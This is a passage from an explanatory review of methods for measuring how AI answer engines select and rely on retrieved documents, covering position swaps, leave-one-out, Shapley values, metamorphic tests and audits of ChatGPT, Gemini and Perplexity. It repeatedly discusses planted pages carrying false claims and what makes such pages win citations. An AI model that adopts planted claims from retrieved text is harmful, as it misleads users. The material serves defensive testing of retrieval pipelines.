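The questions covered ten topics, including travel, cooking and personal finance. The agent ran on GPT-5.4 and could take up to five turns, with up to three searches per turn. Each search returned five pages from Exa, a search service, with up to 10,000 characters of text per page. A typical answer cited six documents and contained 29 citation markers.

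To test position fairly, Selvam and Ghosh needed pairs of documents that an answer could cite for the same fact. Before running any searches, they listed the facts a good answer to each question should contain. Another model, Grok 4.3, then read the retrieved documents without their titles, addresses or ranks and marked which facts each one supported. It had to quote the supporting passage, and software rejected any quote that didn't match the document exactly. Two documents could form a pair if they came from the same search, supported the same fact, didn't contradict each other on it and weren't copies.

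The researchers used fixed rules to pick one pair of documents per question. To decide which document was the target and which was its competitor, they applied a formula to the documents' identifiers, which worked like a coin toss. Nobody saw ranks or citations during the selection. Otherwise, the researchers might have favoured pairs whose citations looked easy to move, which would have exaggerated the effects. In a later blind check, a person confirmed that both documents supported the same fact in 103 of the 113 pairs.

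The replay used four versions of each recorded conversation in a 2×2 design. The target appeared either above or below its competitor, in the two positions the pair had originally occupied. The target's text was either continuous prose or structured with headings and lists or tables. Grok wrote both texts from the original page, with instructions to keep the same facts and a similar length. Software compared each version with the original record and stopped the run if anything else had changed. With search switched off, GPT-5.4 then wrote one new answer per version, 452 in all. The results carried no rank numbers or relevance scores, so the model could tell the ranking only from the order of the documents.

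### One pair in four versions

In one question, an infrequent traveller returning to the United States asks whether to use Mobile Passport Control or Global Entry. The agent's first search returned a page on Mobile Passport Control in first place and a list of frequently asked questions about Global Entry in fifth. Both pages give the $120 fee for Global Entry, and both come from US Customs and Border Protection, so the publisher's reputation can't explain a preference between them. The Global Entry page was the target. This table shows how many times each answer cited it:

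| Text of the target | Target first, competitor fifth | Target fifth, competitor first |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 1 | 0 |
| Structured | 1 | 0 |

The competitor received five to seven citations in every version.

To calculate the effects, a tester scores each version 1 if the answer cites the target at all and 0 if it doesn't. The position effect is the average of the left column minus the average of the right, (1 + 1)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 1. The layout effect is the average of the bottom row minus the average of the top, (1 + 0)/2 − (1 + 0)/2 = 0.

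The opposite happened with two State Department pages about passports. GPT-5.4 cited the target three or four times when its text was structured and never when it was prose, whichever page came first. For that pair, the position effect is 0 and the layout effect is 1.

Selvam and Ghosh picked these pairs as clear illustrations, and most pairs changed less. The researchers averaged pairs whose questions shared an underlying fact, which left 89 independent groups. In 61 of them, layout had no effect on whether answers cited the target. One answer per version is weak evidence about a single pair. If a model cited a page half the time regardless of the version, the pattern in the table would appear by chance for one pair in 16.

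### The observed gap and the controlled effect

In the original searches, the citation rate fell from 85.1 percent for documents first seen at rank 1 to 66.0, 54.0, 49.8 and 42.8 percent at ranks 2 to 5. Differences in relevance may explain much of that decline. About 24 percent of the documents that Grok reviewed supported none of the facts on the list, so the agent had little reason to cite them at any rank. If the search engine tended to rank those documents lower, citation rates would fall with rank even if order had no effect on the model.

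The replay compared documents that were both useful. GPT-5.4 cited prose targets 58.4 percent of the time when they were in the higher place and 48.7 percent when they were in the lower one. It cited structured targets 60.2 and 55.8 percent of the time, respectively. When each of the 89 groups was weighted equally, the higher place raised the chance of a citation by 7.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.1 to 14.9).

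That interval excludes zero, but the position effect was one of 16 secondary tests. Selvam and Ghosh corrected for the number of tests with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 16, the next by 15 and so on. The position effect's p-value was the seventh smallest, so it was multiplied by 10 and rose from 0.035 to 0.35, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The researchers also swapped 56 held-out pairs using the targets' original text and found an effect of 0.0 points (−5.4 to 5.4). This doesn't clearly contradict the main result. If the two sets are independent, the difference between their effects has an interval of roughly −1 to 17 points, so chance could explain it. The change in text could also explain it, since the main run used rewritten targets about half as long as the originals.

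Selvam and Ghosh warn against attributing 7.9 points of the 42.3-point gap between ranks 1 and 5 to position and the rest to relevance. The two figures cover different sets of documents. They also involve different text, because the agent had read the original pages.

The swaps also moved the target by only two places on average, not four. Selvam and Ghosh report how many pairs occupied each combination of ranks, which allows a fairer comparison. The observed gap is 19.1 points for the 17 pairs at ranks 1 and 2, for example, and 7.0 points for the four pairs at ranks 4 and 5. Averaged over all 113 pairs, it is 20.4 points. The controlled effect of 7.9 points is still much smaller, but over half of the apparent drop from 42.3 comes from comparing a four-place move with shorter ones.

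Longer moves had larger effects in the main run but not in the held-out pairs:

| Places moved | Pairs in main run | Effect in points | Held-out pairs | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | −3.3 | 21 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 31 | +13.4 | 15 | −6.7 |
| 3 | 24 | +13.0 | 11 | +9.1 |
| 4 | 10 | +30.0 | 9 | 0.0 |

Each row contains different pairs, and the interval for the ten longest moves in the main run is 0 to 60 points, so the table can't show that distance matters. The average results fit the small effects of position on accuracy that Cuconasu and colleagues found with realistic search results.

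The observed link between rank and citation also varies between pipelines. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the data that ChatGPT's web version sent during its searches. A cited page ranked higher than an uncited page from the same answer about 56 percent of the time with GPT-5.3 and 62 percent with GPT-5.5. The figure would be 50 percent if rank and citation were unrelated. The two models still cited 24 and 19 percent, respectively, of the pages ranked below fifteenth.

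None of these documents contained injected instructions. Pfrommer and colleagues found that a model's response to ordinary text poorly predicts its response to an injection, so a tester would need to repeat the swap with injected content.

### What structured text changed

Before the main run, Selvam and Ghosh declared one primary hypothesis, that structured text would make GPT-5.4 more likely to cite the target at all. The estimated gain was 4.5 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 10.4, so the test was inconclusive. The test had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect was at least about 8.5 points.

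The evidence is stronger for the number of citations. Structured text added 0.50 citations of the target per answer (0.20 to 0.84) to the average of about 2.7 under prose. This was also a secondary test, but the result remained significant after Holm's correction, with a p-value of 0.033. The count rose in 37 groups, stayed the same in 29 and fell in 23.

Selvam and Ghosh conclude that structured text concentrates citations on the target without adding to the answer's total. The evidence for an unchanged total is weak. The total fell by 0.49 citations on average, but the interval runs from a fall of 1.6 to a rise of 0.6, so the total could have risen by 0.5, the target's entire gain. The competitor lost only 0.02 citations on average, so it isn't clear that the target's gain came from the competitor.

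The experiment also can't show that headings and lists caused the gain, because Grok's two texts differed in wording too. Only 36 percent of the sentences in the structured texts appeared word for word in the prose. To isolate layout, the researchers turned each sentence of the prose version into a list item without changing a word. Over all 113 pairs, this raised the chance of a citation by 6.7 percentage points. But in the 30 groups they ran twice, it lowered the chance by 1.7 points the first time and 8.3 points the second, so a publisher can't infer that adding lists will win citations.

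### A two-document test with different results

In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) found nearly the opposite: position was decisive and layout was almost irrelevant. In 252,000 trials, they gave six models invented search results instead of running real searches. Each result contained two product reviews with fictional brand names, and the researchers recorded which one the answer cited first. The two reviews differed in one of 18 factors, such as whether they stated a price. For every factor except position itself, the researchers ran each pair in both orders so that neither review gained from its place.

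The results are odds, so a result of 5 means that the model made the expected winner its first citation five times for every time it didn't, or about 83 percent of the time. The odds for the review in first position ranged from 1,795 to more than 10,000 across the six models, or over 99.9 percent in a typical case. For structured text against dense paragraphs, they ranged from 0.78 to 1.68, or 44 to 63 percent. Vishwakarma and colleagues write that four factors had odds above 100 in every model, but in the odds they list, only relevance and position do.

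The two studies measured different outcomes, which probably explains much of the contrast. In Vishwakarma and colleagues' test, about 86 percent of answers cited a single address. The model usually had to choose between two closely matched reviews, and taking the first is an easy way to break a tie. In Selvam and Ghosh's test, answers cited about six documents, so they could often include both members of a pair.

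Selvam and Ghosh's results look more like the others on measures closer to a choice between two documents. One such measure is the target's share of all citations to its pair. For structured targets, the share was 48.4 percent from the higher place and 37.9 percent from the lower, a difference that remained significant after correction. This comparison covers only the 72 groups whose answers cited the pair in both orders, and the swap itself may have affected which groups those were. Layout, however, had no significant effect after correction on which member of a pair the answer cited first.

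A strong position bias can also hide an effect of layout. Suppose a model prefers the first of two equal reviews at odds of 2,000 to 1, and better layout doubles a review's odds. When the better-formatted review is second, it wins about once in 1,000 trials instead of once in 2,000. Over the 2,400 trials that Vishwakarma and colleagues ran for each factor and model, better layout would add about one win, so the overall split would be close to even, just as it would be if layout had no effect. Larger differences did overcome position, since the models nearly always cited a review about the right product before one about something else, whichever was placed first.

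Vishwakarma and colleagues chose two documents because more would have made it hard to attribute a change to one factor. Going from two documents to four raises the number of possible orders from two to 24. They describe their figures as pairwise preferences, not as estimates of competition among the five to ten or more pages a real pipeline may retrieve.

### How much answers change when nothing is altered

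Selvam and Ghosh measured how often an answer gains or loses a citation by chance. They took the four versions from 30 of their groups and generated a second answer for each. Whether the answer cited the target changed in 18 of 120 cases, or 15 percent. Twelve answers lost the citation and six gained one. The exact number of citations changed in 38 percent of cases. The temperature was 0.2, which allows fairly little randomness.

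The repeated answers also show how much of the variation in measured effects was noise. Each group now had two measurements, e₁ and e₂, of the layout's effect on whether answers cited the target, and these could differ only because the answers varied randomly. The difference between two such measurements has twice the noise variance of either one, so averaging (e₁ − e₂)² over the 30 groups and halving the result gives a noise variance of 0.050. The total variance among effects measured from single answers was 0.112, so noise accounted for an estimated 45 percent of it (0.050/0.112).

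Averaging several answers per version reduces only the noise from variation between answers. With two answers, that noise falls from 0.050 to 0.025, but the other 0.062 reflects real differences between groups and does not change. On these figures, even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by only about a quarter, so a precise test also needs more questions.

Live engines have other sources of variation. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, collected 60,000 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and found that two answers to the same prompt named different first items 32 percent of the time. They can't tell whether the variation came from retrieval, generation or the companies' experiments. Some of it probably arose after retrieval, since ChatGPT's lists differed even when the search query and the cited sites were the same. Both answers in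 the frozen replay came from identical documents, so all of the 15 percent arose during generation. The two percentages measure different outcomes, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the share due to retrieval.

### What a frozen search leaves out

A replay may not reproduce the original run, even when nothing is changed. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) recommend replaying the unedited record and comparing the result with the live run. They saved 24 intermediate states of a simulated task and restored each one five times. The five copies always matched each other, but they differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved states omitted the position of the random number generator, a fault that comparing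 the copies only with each other would have missed.

Selvam and Ghosh's software check is strong evidence that only the intended part of the record changed. However, they report no comparison between unedited replays and the agent's original answers. The instructions also differed: the live agent had to cite factual claims and keep its answer concise, while the replayed model had to cite every factual sentence. Their estimates of position and layout effects therefore apply to the replay setup and may not hold for the agent that ran the searches.

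The replay also only imitates a commercial answer engine. The instructions described the model as part of a product similar to ChatGPT Search, but the researchers reached it through a developer service and supplied pages from Exa. For *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) sent 401 prompts to ChatGPT's chat window and to the developer version of the same model. The two often cited different sources, even when they gave the same answer. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, also concludes that developer interfaces are not a substitute for checking the sources that consumers see. Jiang and colleagues combined Google's results with the pages that OpenAI's developer service retrieved, and together these contained only 26 to 28 percent of the addresses that ChatGPT cited, so a replay built from them would lack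 most of the cited pages.

Even an exact copy of a search captures only one of many possible searches. Jiang and colleagues sent each of 80 queries to ChatGPT 20 times with each of two models. On average, two runs shared about 30 percent of the pages that either retrieved, and over 40 percent of pages appeared in only one of the 20 runs. Selvam and Ghosh's confidence intervals account for differences between questions but not for differences between repeated searches for the same question. In an earlier set of their searches, 49 of the same underlying facts came up under different questions, and the layout effects for those facts didn't repeat. If anything, the effects tended to reverse direction between the two sets, though only four facts had any effect in both.

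The main limitation of a replay is that the search can't respond to the change. An agent that reads an altered document early on may write a different query next, but the frozen record keeps its original later queries and results. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) avoided this by deleting one document at a time and letting the agent continue searching. One question was which political party Hawaii's sixth governor belonged to. An early passage named her as Linda Lingle without giving her party, and the agent used her name in its next query, which found the party. A replay that removed the early passage and regenerated only the answer would still include the later passage that gave her party, so the answer might not change.

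Mukhopadhyay and colleagues classed 36 percent of the documents, by their composite measure, as helping the agent's search even though a model that read only that document answered no better. That figure probably overestimates how often a document matters. They used a small model at temperature zero, which doesn't remove all random variation, and they report no reruns in which nothing was deleted. Answers were also slightly better on average after a deletion. Some of the apparent help may therefore be the ordinary variation that Selvam and Ghosh measured by generating the same answers twice.

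## Removing or altering a document to measure its influence

A position swap keeps the document in the prompt, so it shows how much the document's position matters. Removing the document tests its weight more directly. The tester compares the generator's answers with and without the document.

### Leaving out one document at a time

Deng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Guided Context Selection for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, write the comparison as a formula:

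influence of document *i* = v(all documents) − v(all documents except *i*)

Here v is a score for the generator's answer after reading those documents. This method is called leave-one-out. Deng and colleagues wanted to filter out unhelpful documents, so their v is higher for correct answers, and they need a reference answer for every question. A tester studying injected content can instead set v to 1 if the answer repeats the planted claim and 0 if it doesn't. Testing ten documents takes eleven prompts, and each prompt needs several runs because answers to the same prompt vary.

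Most documents make little difference by this measure. About 80 percent of the documents in Deng and colleagues' training data had an influence near zero, even after the researchers removed near-duplicates.

### Reading one document alone

Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami (2026), in *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs*, propose an influence score that works the other way round. It compares the full set of documents with one document alone:

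influence score of document *i* = H(all documents) − H(document *i* alone)

H is semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. The tester asks the same question many times, groups the answers by meaning and calculates H from how the answers are spread across the groups. H is 0 if all the answers agree, 1 if they split evenly between two meanings and 2 if they split evenly among four.

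Suppose a tester asks when a museum opened and collects eight answers for each prompt. Document A is a planted page with the false date 1987, document B contains a clue to the true date, 1978, and document C is unrelated. With all three documents in the prompt, six answers give 1987 and two give 1978, so the entropy H of the answers is 0.81 bits.

| Document read alone | Eight answers | H | Influence score |
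|---|---|---|---|
| A (planted) | All say 1987 | 0 | 0.81 |
| B (a hint) | Four say 1978, four decline to answer | 1 | −0.19 |
| C (off topic) | Four different answers, twice each | 2 | −1.19 |

The score correctly ranks the planted page first. But H(all documents) is the same in every row, so the ranking depends only on how consistent the answers are when the model reads each document alone. If B had stated 1978 clearly enough for all eight answers to agree, B would have tied with A, even though most of the full-prompt answers followed A.

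To test the score, Gerami and colleagues took questions with five documents each from three public datasets and replaced one document per question with a false one meant to cause a wrong answer. They collected 1,000 wrong answers per dataset. The planted document had the highest influence score in 86 percent of cases, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance, and was always in the top three.

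A stronger baseline is to ask the model which document was its main source. This identified the planted document in 73 to 87 percent of cases, depending on the model and question set. The influence score did better in all nine combinations, but only by an average of 3.6 percentage points, and it requires many more queries. At least one published figure is wrong, because GPT-4's top-two rate on one set is lower than its top-one rate.

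The 86 percent doesn't show that the score detects influence on the final answer, because a document built to produce one particular wrong answer should produce consistent answers when read alone. The researchers also tested only cases in which the model answered wrongly, so they can't say whether the score would rank a planted document just as high when the model ignored it.

Their other test comes closer to removing documents. They generated one answer from the two highest-scoring documents and another from the remaining three, then asked GPT-4 which was more similar to the original answer. GPT-4 chose the answer from the top two in 88 to 97 percent of cases, and 16 human judges mostly made the same choice on 20 questions. High-scoring documents therefore tend to contain the information needed to reproduce the original answer.

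### When several documents carry the same claim

Leave-one-out can miss influential documents when they repeat each other. Suppose two planted pages make the same false claim, and the generator repeats the claim whenever either page is in its context. Removing one page changes nothing, so leave-one-out assigns each an influence of zero, even though removing both would make the claim disappear.

Such copies are common. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, looked for repeated facts in two sets of questions about long documents with charts and tables. In one set, about 20 percent of the questions relied on a fact that also appeared outside the location marked as the evidence. In the other, which includes retrieved passages for each question, 28 percent of the questions had an unmarked passage that could supply a needed fact by itself. A language model labelled the copies,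 and a human check of a sample suggested that it had missed some.

The researchers then covered the marked evidence with a grey box and asked the question again. These are the percentages of correct answers that stayed correct:

| Model | Fact has copies: one location covered | Fact has copies: all known locations covered | Fact has no known copy: location covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 | 31.0 | 15.7 |
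| InternVL3-8B | 76.9 | 30.8 | 20.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8 | 53.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0 | 20.0 | 11.4 |

For 41 to 56 percent of the answers about repeated facts, covering one location had no effect but covering every known copy made the answer wrong. These percentages are rough because each model had only 25 to 32 such answers. Many of the answers in the last column that stayed correct did so because the researchers had missed a visible copy of the fact. A tester who tries to remove a claim from a prompt may also miss a copy.

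Removing every copy of a claim shows whether the answer depends on it, but not which copy the model used. Yuan and colleagues point out that if pages A and B both make the claim, removing A, B or both can't show which page the model relied on.

Retrievers probably make the problem worse. Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, notes that a retriever selects documents by similarity because it can't identify which ones will lead to a correct answer, and that similar documents often repeat each other. Koopman also distinguishes repeated information from repeated wording and from the number of sources behind the information. Deleting a copy reduces all three. A tester could separate them by rewording a copy or attributing it to a different source.

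Documents can also depend on each other. If a question needs one fact from each of two documents, removing either can ruin the answer, so each document gets full credit for the answer. Jain (2026) tested questions of this kind in *CUE-R* and found that removing both supporting documents did far more harm than removing either one. The effects of removing single documents therefore don't reliably predict the effect of removing several together.

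### What fills the gap

When a tester deletes a document from a running pipeline, another usually takes its place in the prompt. Suppose 60 percent of answers make a certain claim while a planted page is in the collection. After the tester deletes the page, the next candidate moves up and makes the same claim, so the rate falls only to 55 percent. If the tester had left that place empty, the rate might have fallen to 10 percent. The 5-point drop estimates the effect of removing the page from the collection, while the 50-point drop estimates how much the generator relied on the page, given the other documents in the prompt.

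Deleting a document from the prompt prevents another from taking its place, but moves every later document up one position. If the generator has a position bias, this shift may cause part of the change in its output. A tester can keep the positions fixed by blanking out the document's text, as Yuan and colleagues did, or by replacing it with neutral text of similar length. Yuan and colleagues also covered random lines of the same total area, which changed 4 to 10 percent of correct answers, far fewer than covering all the copies did.

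Deleting a document can also change an agent's later searches. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared the effect of each deletion with the document's usefulness in a test without further searching, and found practically no rank correlation (−0.026 over 23,322 observations). Random variation in the answers would also push the correlation towards zero, but the result is a reason for caution about using a score such as Gerami and colleagues' for an agent.

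### Averaging over subsets

Shapley values, a concept from cooperative game theory, account for redundancy because each document is tested in many combinations. If the documents are added to an empty prompt one at a time, each document's contribution is the change in v it causes. Its Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders.

Suppose two planted pages, A and B, make the same claim, and a third page, C, is irrelevant. The score v is 1 if the answer repeats the claim and 0 otherwise, and either planted page alone is enough to make the answer repeat it. The three pages can be added in six orders. A comes before B in three of them and contributes 1 each time. In the other three, B has already raised v to 1, so A contributes 0. A's Shapley value is the average of these contributions, 1/2. B's is also 1/2, and C's is 0.

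*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) lists the conditions that only the Shapley value satisfies together. For example, the values must add up to the total effect of the documents, and two documents that contribute equally to every combination must get the same value. Leave-one-out meets the second condition but not the first, because its values can add up to more or less than the total effect.

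| What the claim needs | Leave-one-out: A, B | Shapley: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Either A or B | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Both A and B | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Only A | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Shapley values don't distinguish two copies of the same document from two documents that the generator needs together. Leave-one-out does, so it makes sense to report both. Calculating Shapley values also uses prompts that the pipeline would rarely produce, such as one with only a single document.

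The main drawback is the number of prompts required. An exact calculation needs an answer for every subset of the documents, which means 32 prompts for five documents, 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty. Repeating each prompt five times to reduce noise brings the total for ten documents to 5,120. Removing each document and each pair of documents in turn is a way to check for copies with fewer prompts. It takes 56 prompts for ten documents but would miss a claim that appears in three of them.

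A tester can also save queries by sampling only some of the subsets. Yuan and colleagues tried ContextCite, a tool that removes random parts of the prompt and fits a simple model to the effects. With 128 random removals, a passage with copies scored about a third as high as a comparable passage without copies, and all the copies together scored about as high as the single passage. A tester who flags only documents above a fixed score could therefore miss every copy of a planted claim. Grouping documents by claim before scoring them would avoid this.

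*MaxShapley* (2025) avoids generating new answers. It splits the existing answer into key points and uses a language model to score how well each source supports each point. The value of a subset of sources is the weighted sum of the best support score for each point, and software can then calculate exact Shapley values. Ten sources and six key points need 60 scoring requests, or fewer if the tester combines them. But the method measures how well a source supports the answer, so an honest page and a planted page that support the same sentence equally well get equal credit for it, even if the generator relied on only one.

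### Stating in advance how the answer should change

Removal measures how much an answer changes, while metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, checks whether it changes as it should. The tester states a relation between two outputs and checks whether it holds. For example, adding an irrelevant sentence to the collection should leave the answer the same, and changing a fact should change the answer to match. Neither check needs a reference answer, because the tester compares the pipeline's outputs with each other.

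In *When Knowledge Changes*, Kim and colleagues turned this into 11 kinds of change. Some added noise, such as typos, code fragments, off-topic sentences or a statement contradicting the original. Others altered how the system split documents into chunks, which embedding model it used or how many chunks it retrieved. They applied all 11 to the collection or the retrieval settings and reran the whole pipeline. They also ran frozen-context tests, applying eight of the changes to the retrieved text before it reached the generator.

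The questions came from four financial sets and RepLiQA, a set about fictional people and events. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that the model, GPT-5-mini, got wrong without the documents and right with them. With 300 questions per set, this gave 28,500 tests. The table shows the percentage that violated the expected relation:

| Question set | All changes: collection | All changes: prompt | Added contradiction: collection | Added contradiction: prompt |
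|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepLiQA | 8.1 | 10.2 | 11.5 | 18.0 |
| ConvFinQA | 7.8 | 6.9 | 19.7 | 23.3 |
| FinQA | 6.2 | 5.9 | 18.0 | 26.0 |
| TAT-DQA | 6.0 | 5.8 | 24.7 | 22.3 |
| VQAonBD | 7.7 | 4.9 | 27.6 | 27.0 |

The added contradiction most resembles injected content, but its violation rate doesn't measure how often planted text succeeded. When a change alters the evidence, the expected relation requires the system to adopt the new statement, acknowledge the conflict or decline to answer. In one example, Kim and colleagues counted it as a fault when the pipeline ignored a false statement about a yoga studio and kept the correct answer. In another, they describe a model's adoption of a false statement as a fault that persisted after a repair. A security tester would need to state the opposite relation, that an unreliable source should not change the answer, and count adoptions separately.

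On the financial sets, only 12 to 18 percent, on average, of the questions that failed in either version of a test failed in both. Kim and colleagues conclude that changes to the collection and to the prompt expose different faults. Part of the mismatch could be chance, because they report no tests in which they changed nothing. On RepLiQA, seven of the eight prompt changes had violation rates between 8.3 and 9.7 percent, whatever they did to the text, so some of those answers may have been unstable.

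Kim and colleagues also compared their method with RAGAS, a set of automatic quality scores for retrieval pipelines. They measured how well each method detected wrong answers using F1, which penalises both missed faults and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. The metamorphic checks scored 0.93 to 1.00, while the best RAGAS measure scored 0.57. The comparison's design favours the metamorphic checks, as the researchers partly acknowledge, because every original answer was correct. For a change that should have no effect, checking whether the new answer matches the old one is therefore nearly the same as checking whether it is correct.

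None of the 11 changes deletes a document, but the method extends easily to deletion. Deleting the only page that supports a claim should remove that claim from the answer, while deleting one of two copies of a page should leave the answer unchanged.

### Which documents the test queries reach

A removal test also depends on the queries. If no query retrieves a document, deleting it will appear to have no effect, however strongly the generator would respond to it. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, propose a way to find these gaps:

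chunk coverage = chunks retrieved by at least one test query ÷ all chunks in the collection

If every query retrieves the same three chunks from a collection of 100, coverage is 3 percent, no matter how good the answers are. In five collections of financial documents and patient records, running every available query and retrieving three chunks per search covered only 13 to 38 percent of the chunks. Deleting any one of the remaining chunks would not have changed what those queries retrieved.

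Choosing queries that retrieve new chunks raises coverage sooner. In tests by Kim and colleagues, random selection needed 1.4 to 2.1 times as many queries to reach half of the attainable coverage. Their measure of how early the tests found distinct faults was 10 to 25 percent higher on the four financial sets. On the patient records, the gain was under 1 percent by one quality measure, and random selection did slightly better by another. Some of the gain comes from how the researchers defined a fault. They counted two failures as one fault when the queries retrieved nearly the same chunks, so a failure on a query that retrieved new chunks was more likely to count as a new fault.

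For a planted document, the most useful figure is the coverage of its own chunks. It shows whether removing them could affect the answer to any test query, though a retrieved chunk may still have no effect.

### The access each method needs

| Method | Queries needed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out in the prompt | 11 prompts for ten documents | Control of the generator's prompt |
| Influence score | 11 prompts for ten documents, each run many times | Control of the generator's prompt |
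| Exact Shapley values | 1,024 prompts for ten documents | Control of the generator's prompt |
| MaxShapley | Up to ten scoring requests per key point | The answer and the documents' text |
| Deletion from the collection | The same query before and after | Control of the collection |
| Metamorphic test | The same query before and after | Control of the collection, settings or prompt |
| Chunk coverage | One search per query | The retrieved chunks and the size of the collection |

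A company that uses a hosted search service for its own files may control the collection but not the prompt sent to the generator. It can test the whole pipeline by deleting a file, waiting for the service to update its index and asking the same question again. To test the generator alone, the company would have to delete the file's text from the prompt.

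## Measuring source selection and use in live answer engines

Someone testing ChatGPT or Google can't remove a rival's page from the search index or blank out a document in the prompt. But they can ask many questions repeatedly, record the answers and links, and estimate statistically how much the search, the pages and the model's training each contribute to the answers. Three studies from 2026 did this for ordinary pages and brands, but a planted page has to pass through the same search and answer steps.

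### Being cited and being used

Zhang and colleagues sent 602 prompts to ChatGPT, Google and Perplexity and downloaded the cited pages. To estimate how much each page shaped the answer, they gave it an influence score between 0 and 1:

influence = 0.20 × references + 0.15 × earliness + 0.20 × coverage + 0.25 × similarity + 0.20 × overlap

"References" is the number of times the answer refers to the page, divided by three and capped at 1. "Earliness" is higher when the first reference comes sooner, and "coverage" is the share of the answer's paragraphs linked to the page. "Similarity" compares the words of the page and the answer, and "overlap" measures how many two- and three-word sequences they share.

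Suppose an answer refers to a page twice, starting a fifth of the way through, and the page covers half of the paragraphs. If similarity is 0.30 and overlap is 0.07, the score is 0.133 + 0.12 + 0.10 + 0.075 + 0.014 = 0.44.

| Engine | Citations per prompt | Average influence of a cited page |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.88 | 0.271 |
| Google | 12.06 | 0.058 |
| Perplexity | 16.35 | 0.065 |

ChatGPT cited the fewest pages, but each had more influence on average. Multiplying the two columns gives a total influence of about 1.9 for ChatGPT, 0.7 for Google and 1.1 for Perplexity, so ChatGPT's higher average isn't due only to fewer pages sharing the credit.

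However, the score partly measures how an engine displays its links. A page that the answer links to three times, starting in the first line, scores about 0.35 even if the answer uses none of its words, which is above the average score for ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues list a version of the score without these link components as a future check.

The researchers observed the answers, the links and the text of the pages they could download, but not which pages the engines retrieved. They inferred that a model had used a page from how closely the answer resembled it. Two pages with the same wording would therefore both score well even if the model had used only one, and a model might state a fact from its training data in much the same words as a cited page.

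Citation counts alone can be a misleading measure of influence. News sources supplied 16 to 31 percent of each engine's citations, but the average news page had an influence score of 0.07, compared with 0.21 for an encyclopedia page.

### Pages that search returned but the answer didn't cite

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, came closer to observing retrieval. They collected 143,249 answers to 651 questions about home internet service in the United States, asked daily for 90 days. These answers showed only text and links. They then sent the questions 13 more times to the same ChatGPT and Gemini models through developer services, but couldn't do this for Perplexity. ChatGPT's service returned its search queries and a ranked list of pages. Gemini's returned its queries and the sources it used, but no ranked list.

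ChatGPT's searches returned 26 pages per question on average, and its answers cited three. It cited 43.8 percent of the pages ranked first, 12.2 percent of those ranked sixth to tenth and 3.5 percent of those ranked eleventh to twentieth. A planted page could therefore turn up in many searches but rarely be cited. ChatGPT's list of citations, like other source lists, isn't a full record of what the model read.

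All 22,315 addresses that ChatGPT cited in the replay were on its lists, which suggests that it doesn't cite pages from memory. But if OpenAI's software automatically adds every cited page to these lists, they would also include any pages cited from memory.

Some logs may leave out pages that the model read but did not cite, which hides the difference between retrieved and cited pages. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) reports that the pages in GPT-4o's log matched its citations almost perfectly, apparently because of this omission. GPT-4o is an earlier model, but any new log is worth checking for the same problem.

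The number of displayed citations depends on how researchers collect them. Zhang and colleagues found 16 citations per prompt on Perplexity, while Chen and Koudas found none in 96 percent of its answers. The likely reason is that Chen and Koudas counted only links in the answer text, whereas Perplexity's API returns citations in a separate field.

Audits of displayed citations measure only the sources users can see. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) submitted 712 human-written queries to four engines through their ordinary interfaces. An AI-text detector classified about 16 percent of the cited sources as AI-generated. The share among all the pages the engines read could be higher or lower, because an engine may be more likely to cite some kinds of pages than others.

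### What the model already knew

An answer can also contain information that didn't come from any retrieved page. In 46 percent of the cases where ChatGPT named a brand that wasn't in the question, no cited page named it either. Chen and Koudas attribute this to the model's own knowledge, which is probably part of the explanation. But about 23 of the 26 pages returned for a typical question went uncited, and some of them may have named the brand. The researchers also couldn't analyse about a third of the cited pages.

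As a more direct measure, they turned search off and asked each model which brands and websites it would recommend. ChatGPT included a brand in its searches 67 percent of the time when it had recommended that brand for the same question with search off, and 11 percent of the time when it had not. Prior knowledge may therefore influence which pages the engine finds, as well as what it writes after reading them.

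A second set of 55 questions covered business software from small vendors, which ChatGPT's model had little information about. The odds that ChatGPT named one of these vendors were 39.7 times as high when a cited third-party page also named it, compared with 4.2 times as high for the large internet providers. These are associations, but they suggest that a planted page would have more influence on subjects the model has little information about.

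### How much retrieval explains

Publishers often add a section of frequently asked questions (FAQs), hoping to earn citations. When Chen and Koudas compared pages from different websites, those with FAQ sections had 18.1 percent more citations. When they compared pages from the same website, those with FAQ sections had 3.4 percent fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. FAQ sections were more common on websites that the engines cited often.

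When the researchers compared pages within the same website, which removes this kind of confounding, only two of the 14 page features passed all five robustness tests. These measured how closely the page's title and its best-matching paragraph resembled the questions.

All 14 features together explained just 2.8 percent of the variation in ChatGPT's citation counts among pages of the same website. Most of the rest wasn't chance. Over all three engines, Chen and Koudas counted each page's citations separately on odd and even days, and the two counts had a correlation, r, of 0.82. A standard formula, Spearman–Brown, converts this into the reliability of the 90-day total:

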